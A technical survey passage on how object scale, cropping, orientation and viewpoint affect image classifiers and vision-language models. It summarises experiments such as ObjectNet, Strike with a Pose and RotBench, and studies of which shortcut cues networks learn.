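Another possible explanation for the weak effect of lighting is that the models are largely insensitive to brightness, in which case it would have little effect even if it were strongly tied to gender. Hirota and colleagues changed only brightness, the aspect of lighting that developers most often vary in training, and not shadows or time of day. Darkening only the photographs of women would help separate the two explanations. If the bias score still barely changed, the models would be insensitive to brightness.

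## Size in the image and relative to other objects

"Scale" can mean an object's image size (the number of pixels it fills), its relative size (how large it looks beside other things in view), or its real size (its length in metres).

A toy car photographed close up can have the same image size as a real car 60 times as long. This happens if the toy is 7.5 centimetres long and 75 centimetres from the camera, while the real car is 4.5 metres long and 45 metres away, because each is a tenth as long as its distance from the camera. A hand resting beside the toy would look more than twice as long as the car, which is good evidence that the car is a toy. But relative size indicates real size only when the two objects are about equally far from the camera, since a hand held near the lens can look longer than a real car across the street.

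A single photograph is not enough to determine an object's real size unless something about the camera or the scene is already known. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open vision-language models 331 questions about the dimensions of objects they had measured with a tape. The best two models came within 10% of the true figure on 30.8% of the questions, and a person scored 39.3%. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% from the questions alone, so knowing how large a microwave usually is works about as well as looking at a picture of one. Guessing from the usual size would fail on a toy car if the question just called it a car.

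### How distance and cropping set image size

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, start from the usual formula for a camera:

$$r=\frac{fR}{Z}$$

Here $R$ is the object's real width, $Z$ its distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, and $r$ the object's width in the picture. Doubling the distance halves $r$, so the object covers a quarter as many pixels.

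Cropping then changes the size again, because many networks take pictures of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. In standard training, a program cuts out a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and stretches it to that size. In testing, it usually shrinks the whole photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. For a horse 200 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000, this gives:

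| Part of the photograph used | Width of the horse in the network's input |
|---|---|
| Training, whole photograph | 45 pixels |
| Training, half of the area | 63 pixels |
| Training, 8% of the area | 158 pixels |
| Testing | 51 pixels |

With random crops in training, an object is on average about 0.8 times as wide in testing as in training. A CNN has no built-in way to recognise the same object at a different size, so this mismatch can lower its accuracy. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on larger versions of the test pictures. Accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Objects are 1.29 times as wide at 288 pixels as at 224, close to the factor of 1.25 that would cancel the average mismatch.

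Larger pictures also contain more detail, which could explain some of the gain. But the researchers also found that, for test pictures of 224 pixels, training at 160 pixels worked better than training at 224. The test pictures were equally detailed in both cases, so the size mismatch does seem to matter. It is an invariance failure rather than a shortcut, because random cropping enlarges objects of every class in the same way, so the enlargement does not indicate the class.

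### Zooming to the right region

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger range of sizes in *ImageNet-Hard*. They made 324 views of each test picture by resizing it to 36 scales and cropping around nine positions. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the network got at least one view right.

By this measure, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.8% to 96.8% for a ResNet-50 and from 56.2% to 90.0% for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of newer networks' advantage may come from finding the right region and scale, rather than from better describing what is there.

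These scores are an upper limit, because picking the successful view requires knowing the answer. With 1,000 classes, 324 different random guesses would include the right one 32.4% of the time. That baseline is probably too low for a trained network, whose wrong answers tend to be similar to the right one. A network that gives similar scores to three breeds of terrier may well name each of them in some view. The experiment shows that changing the framing can produce the right answer for most misclassified pictures, but not that the network recognised the object better in that view.

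Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine positions. The centre worked best in every dataset, but in ImageNet the gap between it and the worst position was at most about five points. The gap was about 25 points in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and 23 in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and places. Enlarging the centre of the ImageNet-A pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. So some of the difficulty that people attribute to strange objects or poses in these tests comes from small objects in cluttered pictures.

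To find errors that framing doesn't explain, the researchers collected pictures that one CLIP model had misclassified in all 324 views. They removed those with doubtful labels and named the remaining 10,980 pictures ImageNet-Hard. The best network they tested scored 39.0% on this set, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. It also had the highest input resolution, 800 pixels, while the well-known ImageNet networks with 224-pixel inputs scored below 19% on ImageNet-Hard.

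Zooming clearly does not fix every error, but the errors that remain on these pictures can't be attributed to a single cause. Some of the pictures are sketches or have added fog or noise, and an estimated 14.7% still have wrong labels.

### Small objects and their surroundings

When an object shrinks, its surroundings fill more of the picture. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested whether networks then rely on them more. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures along their bounding boxes, filled the holes with plausible scenery, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. Each object appeared on its own background and on one from another picture. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy with the object in the centre of a 224-pixel picture, before and after further training on equal numbers of all the combinations:

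| Width of the pasted box | Own background, before | Other background, before | Own background, after | Other background, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 72.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| 84 pixels | 62.2% | 23.4% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| 56 pixels | 45.8% | 11.8% | 62.3% | 54.6% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 17 points for the largest objects and by 34 or more for the smaller ones. The extra training reduced the drop for the smallest objects to about 8 points, so their pixels still contained enough information to identify many of them. Shrinking an object generally hurt recognition more than moving it to a corner. In one example, a different network recognised a goldfish at 112 pixels but labelled it "sea lion" at 84. The pasted boxes have visible edges and contain parts of the original background, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary photographs.

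*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* provides evidence from unaltered photographs. The researchers removed one of a transformer's 196 image patches at a time and recorded how much its confidence in the right class fell. They divided the largest fall for any patch outside the object's box by the largest fall for any patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most important patch lay outside the box.

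For correctly classified images, an ordinary vision transformer's average ratio was 0.88 when the object covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered more than 120. For images that at least one of three models had misclassified, the averages were 1.63 and 0.39. Some classes of very small objects had much higher ratios even in correctly classified images, such as 3.84 for hockey pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls.

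This pattern may arise partly because small objects cover few patches. A ball covering two patches has two chances to produce a large fall, while the rest of the picture has 194. For correctly classified pictures, the ratio of the average fall outside the box to the average fall inside it was lower for small objects, at 0.37 compared with 0.64. A typical patch of scenery therefore matters little when the object is small, although one particular patch, such as a player's helmet, may matter more than the puck.

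### When an object is too large for its scene

People use relative size when they search for things. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues gave 60 people one second to decide whether a computer-generated scene contained a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In some scenes, the object was three to four times its normal size.

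People missed the giant objects more often than the normal ones, even though the giant objects filled more pixels. Even when their eyes landed on the object, people missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones, so failing to look does not explain the difference. In a control condition, the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so that the toothbrush was as large in the image as the giant one but in normal proportion to the sink. People then found it almost every time, which shows that they missed the giant objects because of their size relative to the scene, not their size in the image.

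The researchers also tested three object detectors of the time, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of these scenes and 31 others. The detectors' confidence did not fall when the object was too large. Faster R-CNN also gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. People rarely made such mistakes. The researchers had chosen these photographs because the detector misidentified objects in them, so they don't show how often it fails.

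Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people's misses are a side effect of a useful strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object's shape favours "toothbrush" by 50 to 1, but only one toothbrush in 1,000 is as large as this object, compared with one in ten of the other things it might be. The size favours "something else" by 100 to 1, so the combined odds are 2 to 1 against a toothbrush, and rejecting it is the right decision in an ordinary bathroom. If a third of toothbrushes were giant, the odds would be about 167 to 1 in favour of a toothbrush, and someone who still expected giant ones to be rare would be wrong to reject it.

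Like a sandy background in photos of camels, expected size is useful evidence in typical cases but causes errors in unusual ones. A classifier that ignores expected size will recognise a giant toothbrush but may also mistake a toy car for a real one. People can adjust to unusual sizes, and in the experiment their disadvantage with giant objects shrank in the last block of trials.

### Vision-language models and small details

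Current vision-language models still miss small details. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, showed that size itself is a cause by giving models an enlarged crop along with the original picture. With the crop, GPT-4o's accuracy at reading text that filled less than 0.5% of the picture rose from 65.8% to 75.6%, while its accuracy on text filling at least 5% rose only from 69.2% to 71.7%. The four open models they examined gave extra weight to the part of the picture containing the answer even when they answered incorrectly, so they had usually located the text but could not read it.

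Sometimes the detail is gone before the model receives the picture. In a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, a car 20 pixels wide reaches Claude at a width of about 6 pixels, according to Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, because the service shrinks large pictures. They asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, and then repeated them with each photograph also cut into four or nine overlapping tiles:

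| Model | Whole photograph | With tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% |

Shrinking is only part of the explanation, because tiles also helped the Claude models by 5 to 12 points on photographs the service had left at full size. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) identifies two causes. One is that a small object gets too few visual tokens, the units into which a model divides a picture. With the pixels unchanged, Gemini 3.8 found 44% of targets 8 pixels wide at its lowest token setting and 71% at its highest. The other is that the model has to search and report too much at once. Packing eight tiles of a drawing into one picture without shrinking them reduced the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found from 77%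 to 47%.

Losing a detail can also lead to a confident guess. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly when it saw the photograph in tiles but not when it saw only the whole photograph. The Gemini models gave confident wrong answers to 43–48% of these questions, and the Claude models to 5–9%. It is unknown whether the guesses came from the surroundings.

### Size as a cue for distance and for class

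Vision-language models use an object's size in the image as a shortcut when they judge distance. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In the easy cases, the closer object looked larger and sat lower in the picture, as closer objects often do. In the cases marked "size misleads" below, the farther object looked larger.

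| Model | Rendered scenes, cues agree | Rendered scenes, size misleads | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, size misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 50.2% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 97.6% | 43.8% | 89.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6% | 32.6% | 86.9% | 64.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so Gemma's 32.6% means it usually chose the larger-looking object. When two objects in the photographs clearly differed in image size, the larger-looking one was closer only 58.1% of the time. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) also found that models relying on size lost accuracy as the farther object grew.

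There is little evidence that classifiers use size as a shortcut when naming objects in natural photographs. Such a shortcut is possible, because Fatima and colleagues found that ImageNet's classes differ in how much of the frame they typically fill, with toyshops filling the most and balance beams the least. But their experiment measured how size affects reliance on the background and did not test whether an object's small size in the image makes a network answer "balance beam".

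*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports an "area-weighted shortcut" in classifiers that use an image generator to check which caption best reconstructs a picture. These classifiers add up the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large object affects the choice of caption more than a small one. The shortcut does not involve a typical size for each class.

A direct test would shrink objects that normally fill the frame, place them on a plain background, and compare the network's errors with those on full-size copies blurred to the same level of detail. If the network mistook the shrunken objects for classes that usually look small more often than it did the blurred copies, it would be using size as a cue for class. If both versions produced the same errors, the loss of detail would be enough to explain them.

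## Orientation and viewpoint

Orientation is how far an object is turned within the image plane, like a photograph rotated on a table. The same surfaces stay visible as orientation changes. Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera views the object, and changing it hides some surfaces and reveals others.

### The geometry of pose

Rotating a picture counter-clockwise by an angle $\theta$ about its centre moves the pixel at $(x,y)$ to:

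$$(x',\,y')=(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\;\;x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta)$$

Rotating an image moves its pixels around the centre. A 90° anticlockwise turn, for example, moves a pixel from 100 places right of the centre to 100 places above it. Turning the image back restores the original, apart from slight blurring and any corners that fell outside the frame. A CNN can still misclassify the rotated image because its filters do not turn with it. A filter that responds to horizontal edges will not respond to the same edges once they are vertical.

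No such formula exists for viewpoint, because the picture from a new viewpoint depends on surfaces that the original picture doesn't show. If a mug's handle is hidden behind it, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the mug has one.

The view of an object depends only on how the object and the camera are placed relative to each other. If $X$ is a point on the object, its position relative to the camera is:

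$$X_{\text{camera}}=R_{\text{camera}}\,R_{\text{object}}\,X+t$$

Here $R_{\text{object}}$ turns the object in the room, $R_{\text{camera}}$ converts directions in the room into directions relative to the camera, and $t$ is the object's position as measured from the camera. The view of the object depends on the two rotations only through their product, so giving a chair a quarter turn on the spot produces the same view of it as walking a quarter circle around it in the opposite direction.

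Walking around an object and turning it change the background and lighting in different ways. Walking around a chair puts a different wall behind it, while the window still lights the same side of the chair. If the chair is turned instead, the wall stays the same but the window lights another side. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes a studio that controls these factors separately. It has a turntable with eight positions, 11 cameras on an arch, five lighting conditions and three focus settings, which gives 1,320 pictures of each object per background.

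A fallen chair can differ from an upright one in orientation or in viewpoint. If it has tipped sideways and the camera still faces its front, only its orientation in the picture has changed. If it has tipped onto its back, the viewpoint has changed, because the camera now faces the underside of the seat. Many experiments mix the two changes, and the term "pose" covers both.

### Can a pose point to a class?

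People usually photograph things from the front and the right way up. As *Objaverse* (2022) points out, few people would take a picture of a television from the floor behind it. Training images therefore show few other poses, which can lead to an invariance failure. A network can use pose as a shortcut only if different classes have different standard poses.

Nearly all photographs of faces are upright, but so are nearly all photographs of dogs, houses and cars. Being upright is therefore poor evidence for "face", and a network that fails on an upside-down face was probably just trained on too few of them. Orientation can become a shortcut when it differs between classes. If the bats in a dataset hang upside down and the birds perch upright, a network could learn to label any upside-down animal "bat", and would then mislabel an upside-down photograph of a bird.

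A network might mislabel a car seen from above for either of two reasons. Few people photograph cars from that direction, so the network may not have learned what a car's roof looks like. But people often photograph pizzas and manhole covers from above, so the network may treat the viewpoint as evidence of those classes. As with dark photographs, researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether unrelated objects seen from above tend to get the same few wrong labels.

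Some datasets link viewpoint to class. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) notes that the standard UIUC3D dataset has an uneven mix of categories and viewpoints, which makes controlled experiments difficult. The paper's own Biased-Cars dataset combines five car models with five ranges of viewing angle, each 18° wide. If the training images showed each model from only one range, and a different range for each model, the viewing angle would perfectly predict the model.

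### Searching pose space with rendered objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to look for poses that networks misclassify. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects on a plain background, choosing objects that occur in traffic and have an ImageNet class, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83.2% of renderings from common viewpoints, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet's photographs, so the rendering itself was not the main cause of misclassification.

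The researchers then gave each object random rotations and positions. For the median object, the network recognised only 3.09% of the resulting pictures. The paper's often-quoted claim that networks misclassify 97% of an object's "pose space" comes from this result.

The 97% error rate reflects random positions as well as random rotations, so it doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone. The positions varied in distance from the camera, and the network's correct answers were concentrated among objects close to it. Some objects were probably cut off at the edge, because only the object's centre had to be inside the frame. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because the search gave every rotation the same chance, including views from underneath that hardly anyone photographs. Still, rotation clearly mattered, since the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look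 much the same from every side.

In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically between 8° and 10°, depending on the axis.

In one of the paper's examples, Inception-v3 recognised a school bus from the front but not when it was overturned. Hardly any ImageNet class usually appears overturned, so the pose should not make any particular wrong label more likely, and the errors mostly fit that expectation. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels at a confidence of at least 0.7.

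AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are less informative than they look, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so if poses and classes were strongly linked in that dataset, the networks should have agreed more often.

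Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes are strongly associated with certain poses. They listed each object's 50 most frequent labels in bright, medium and dark light, and found that about 47% of the labels that appeared on at least one list appeared on all three. But the object was the same each time, so its shape or colours could explain the repeated labels.

Training on unusual poses helped mainly with familiar objects. After AlexNet had trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those particular objects look like from all sides, because training on about one 3D model per class gave it little chance to learn anything more general.

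### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested unusual poses with real objects. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects at home. For each picture, a phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations. The worker then lined up the object with an animated box on the screen, usually to within about 20°. The researchers kept 50,000 pictures of 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

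Six networks trained on ImageNet and published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own pictures, counting only the classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152, for example, recognised 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class raised this only to 50%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three factors they varied, reporting gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even when the settings make no difference. If a network recognised 30% of a class's pictures in every room, with about 40 pictures per room, chance alone would put the best of the four rooms about 15 points above the worst. For three viewpoints with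 about 55 pictures each, the gap would be about 10 points. The reported gaps are therefore weak evidence of how much each factor contributed.

Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also left some correlation between pose and class, because some objects are harder to turn than others and a full-length ironing board, for example, is hard to balance on its tip.

The main published objection, made by Borji (2021) in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, is that networks trained mostly on pictures of single objects had been tested on cluttered scenes containing several. He drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on whole pictures, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. Average accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9%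 to 70.3%.

Barbu and colleagues had described the objects as centred and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered, and Borji did not check this by counting the objects in the scenes. Cropping also makes the object larger in the network's input, so part of the gain may come from size. Either way, pose cannot account for all of the 40 to 45 points.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), an earlier version of the reanalysis, lists further problems: some labels are wrong, hands cover some of the objects, and people cannot recognise others. Barbu and colleagues had reported human accuracy of about 95%, but their seven annotators named the objects present in a whole scene, a different task from recognising one object out of context. Borji still estimated that at least 15 points of the drop would remain after a generous allowance for cropping, and he considered ObjectNet a useful test.

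Newer networks have closed much of the gap. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five image encoders trained on captioned images. They score 73.0% to 82.2% on ObjectNet and 80.4% to 84.3% on ImageNet, with differences of 1.6 to 7.4 points for individual encoders. These figures somewhat understate the gap, because the usual version of ObjectNet includes only some of the dataset's classes, according to *Perception Encoder* (2025), and choosing among fewer classes is easier.

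### People and networks on unusual poses

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) separated the effect of rotation from those of distance and position. They rendered 17 objects, turned them about one axis at a time and tested 38 networks. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than for objects within 10° of upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop.

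Rotating an object within the image plane lowered most networks' performance almost as much as rotating it to show other sides. When the rotation showed other sides, all the networks performed worst at about 90°. The best networks performed well when the whole image was rotated, probably because they had been trained on rotated images, but this training did not fully prevent the drop in performance when only the object was rotated.

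Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, whereas the strongest networks did better when the background turned too, as it would if a real camera were rotated. Abbas and Deny think that weaker networks gain from familiar scenery, while the mismatch between object and scenery hurts stronger ones. Turning only the background made the weaker networks less accurate, which supports the first half of this explanation.

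The best network sometimes mistook an object for something that looks similar. It labelled a tank at 90° "shield" and a bicycle "unicycle". These errors are more likely to have occurred because the visible side of the object resembled something else than because the network associated the pose with a class. When a hammerhead shark's head was out of view, the network labelled the animal as another kind of shark, as a person probably would.

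Rotation and small size together did more harm than either alone. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rotated and resized})\approx P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rotated})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{resized})$$

A network that is right 70% of the time on rotated objects and 80% of the time on resized ones would thus be right about 56% of the time on objects that are both rotated and resized. This would help explain why accuracy was so low in the random search by Alcorn and colleagues, which changed everything at once.

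Accuracy fell far less on real objects filmed by people walking around them, averaging 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. The objects presumably stood in their normal positions while the camera moved, so the test covered few of the more unusual poses.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as networks. They rendered 51 objects without a background, upright and in up to two unusual poses each. People and networks chose between the right name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%.

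| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the unusual poses because EfficientNet-L2 got them wrong, and they used that network's own answer as the incorrect option. The five other networks scored 54.2% on those poses and 80.0% on the rest. People with enough time made almost no errors on either set, so the gap between people and networks does not depend on the selection. Gemini's result shows that models could already match people on such pictures in 2024, though the researchers could not say whether this was due to its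 training data or its way of processing images.

Small turns did little harm, as the five networks still recognised between 91.1% and 100% of the objects at 10° from upright. Alcorn and colleagues therefore probably found errors after turns of 8° to 10° partly because their network could barely recognise the objects in their starting poses, although they also used an older network, which may have contributed.

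People who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds scored about as low as the networks but made different errors. All the networks chose "matchstick" for a stretcher, perhaps because of its thin legs, whereas most people chose correctly. People had trouble choosing between "jellyfish" and "lampshade" for a picture of a jellyfish, but the networks did not. From looking through examples, Ollikka and colleagues suggest that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on details, but the study did not vary structure and detail separately.

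Training on several views of the same scene may help models handle unfamiliar viewpoints. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), models and more than 300 people picked out the object that did not match the others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9 and VGGT, a model trained on multiple views, scored 83.0. DINOv2-Large, the single-image network that VGGT uses as its encoder, scored 28.5. The task was to match objects rather than name them, so the result doesn't show that a classifier built this way would recognise an overturned bus.

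### Searching for the worst viewpoints

Rendering requires a 3D model, which most objects in photographs do not have. ViewFool, a method from 2022, builds one from several photographs of an object. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes this model as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns to draw the object from new directions. ViewFool then searches for a range of viewpoints that fool a classifier, which is more useful than finding a single viewpoint because a real camera is unlikely to match one exact angle.

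The same paper objects that ViewFool does not find sufficiently varied viewpoints. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, introduced GMVFool, which searches for several clusters of bad viewpoints at once, and used it to build a test set called ImageNet-V+. They also trained classifiers against these viewpoints. In simplified form, the training looks for a network $f$ that minimises:

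$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{p_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\Big[\ell\big(f(\text{object } i \text{ seen from } v),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

For each object $i$, the search finds the distribution of viewpoints $p_i$ that gives the highest average loss, and training then adjusts the network to lower that loss. Ruan and colleagues report that this made a range of classifiers considerably more robust to changes in viewpoint. Test sets built with such a search contain viewpoints chosen for their difficulty, so error rates on them don't show how often a classifier fails on typical photographs.

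### Telling how a picture is turned

Recognising a rotated dog does not require knowing that it is rotated. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested that knowledge by asking vision-language models whether a picture was upright or turned by 90°, 180° or 270° counter-clockwise. The table gives accuracy on 50 pictures, each shown in all four positions:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
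|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers discarded pictures that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong, but the gap is still very large at 90° and 270°. GPT-5's two scores there add up to 100%, which is what a model would get if it always detected that a picture was sideways but guessed the direction. When GPT-4o had to choose between just clockwise and counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for more than 80% of the pictures, whichever way they were turned.

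Some of the missing information can be recovered. Niu and colleagues turned each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the model for the orientation of each version, subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took a majority vote. For example, a picture at 270° becomes upright after another 90°. If the model then answers "upright", subtracting 90° from 360° gives the correct 270°. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270° from 21% to 86%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other pictures brought its accuracy at 180° to about 80%, but whenever its accuracy at 90° rose, its accuracy at 270° fell, and vice versa.

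RotBench did not ask the models to name the objects, so its errors say nothing about recognition. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, tested both recognition across views and reasoning about rotation. In one task, a model has to find the odd car out among four pictures, three of which show the same car from different sides. In another, called mental rotation, the question describes a turn, such as 135° clockwise, and the model has to pick the picture that shows the result. The scores correct for guessing:

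$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

With four options, an accuracy of 85% gives (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8.

| | Finding the odd car | Mental rotation, cars | Mental rotation, household items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o perfectly matched cars seen from different sides but did no better than chance at mental rotation. Colour or wheels may be enough to match a car, so the perfect score does not prove 3D understanding. The results do show that a model can recognise an object from several sides and still fail at mental rotation.

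The wording of the question caused other errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked which way a person had turned between two pictures. It scored 0.94 when the question meant the viewer's left and right, but −0.66 when it meant the person's own. A score so far below zero means that the model usually gave the opposite answer, so it had evidently detected the turn but described it from the viewer's perspective instead of the person's.

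Newer models do better on broader tests of visual reasoning. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on 24 tasks that include transforming flat figures and matching views of 3D shapes, and 80.6% on nonstandard versions. But in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people still led the best models by 16 to 27 points on tasks that combine several views of an object. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), vision-language models were worse than SIFT at judging how a camera had moved between two pictures. SIFT is a much older method that matches small details between the pictures and uses geometry to calculate the movement.

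## Which cue a network learns when several would work

Most training sets contain several cues that a network could use to predict the label. If every banana in a collection is yellow, curved and about as long as a hand, a rule based on colour, shape or size would label all of them correctly. To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers build artificial training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well, and test the network on pictures in which those cues predict different labels.

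### Four cues that all predict the label

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used DSprites, a set of small pictures that each show one simple shape on a black background. The experiment had four steps:

1. They picked four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) and three values of each.
2. They tied the values together, so that each of three classes had its own colour, size, shape and orientation. The training set therefore contained only 3 of the 81 possible combinations. The position of the shape varied at random.
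3. They trained a network on this set, where any one of the four cues is enough for perfect accuracy.
4. They tested it on all 81 combinations and scored its answers four times, treating a different cue as the correct label each time.

The paper illustrates the idea with a training set that contains only small red squares (class 1), medium green triangles (class 2) and large blue ellipses (class 3), so size, shape and colour each predict the class. A small blue triangle would then belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. If the network assigns it to class 3, it has used colour.

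A network that uses only colour scores 100% when the images are labelled by colour. It scores 33.3% when they are labelled by any other cue, because in a third of the combinations that cue corresponds to the same class as the colour.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer ten times each, from different random starting points. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% on the other cues, so they hardly used them. The ResNet also made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues that could each predict the label, the networks relied most on scale, and the order of the rest stayed the same.

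When the experiment was repeated with photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. The paper attributes this to skin colour, but the experiment did not vary skin colour separately. The three labels together also did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on the familiar combinations, so the networks had probably learned another, unlabelled cue.

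### Simplicity as an explanation

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how simple each cue is to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they looked for the smallest version of their ResNet that could learn to name each cue with less than 1% error on the training pictures:

| Cue | Adjustable numbers needed |
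|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is the same order as in the main experiment. The link between the two comes from earlier theoretical work, which found that if someone filled a network with random numbers, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ would have an upper limit that shrinks with its complexity $K(f)$:

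$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $a$ is positive. Each increase of $1/a$ in complexity halves the limit. If simple rules take up much more of the space of possible networks than complex ones do, training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

To check this, the researchers took networks that already relied on one cue, perturbed their weights and retrained them on data where all the cues predicted the label. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while networks that had relied on other cues gradually switched to colour. In this test, though, shape came second and scale third, so the evidence for the middle of the order is weaker than the evidence for its ends.

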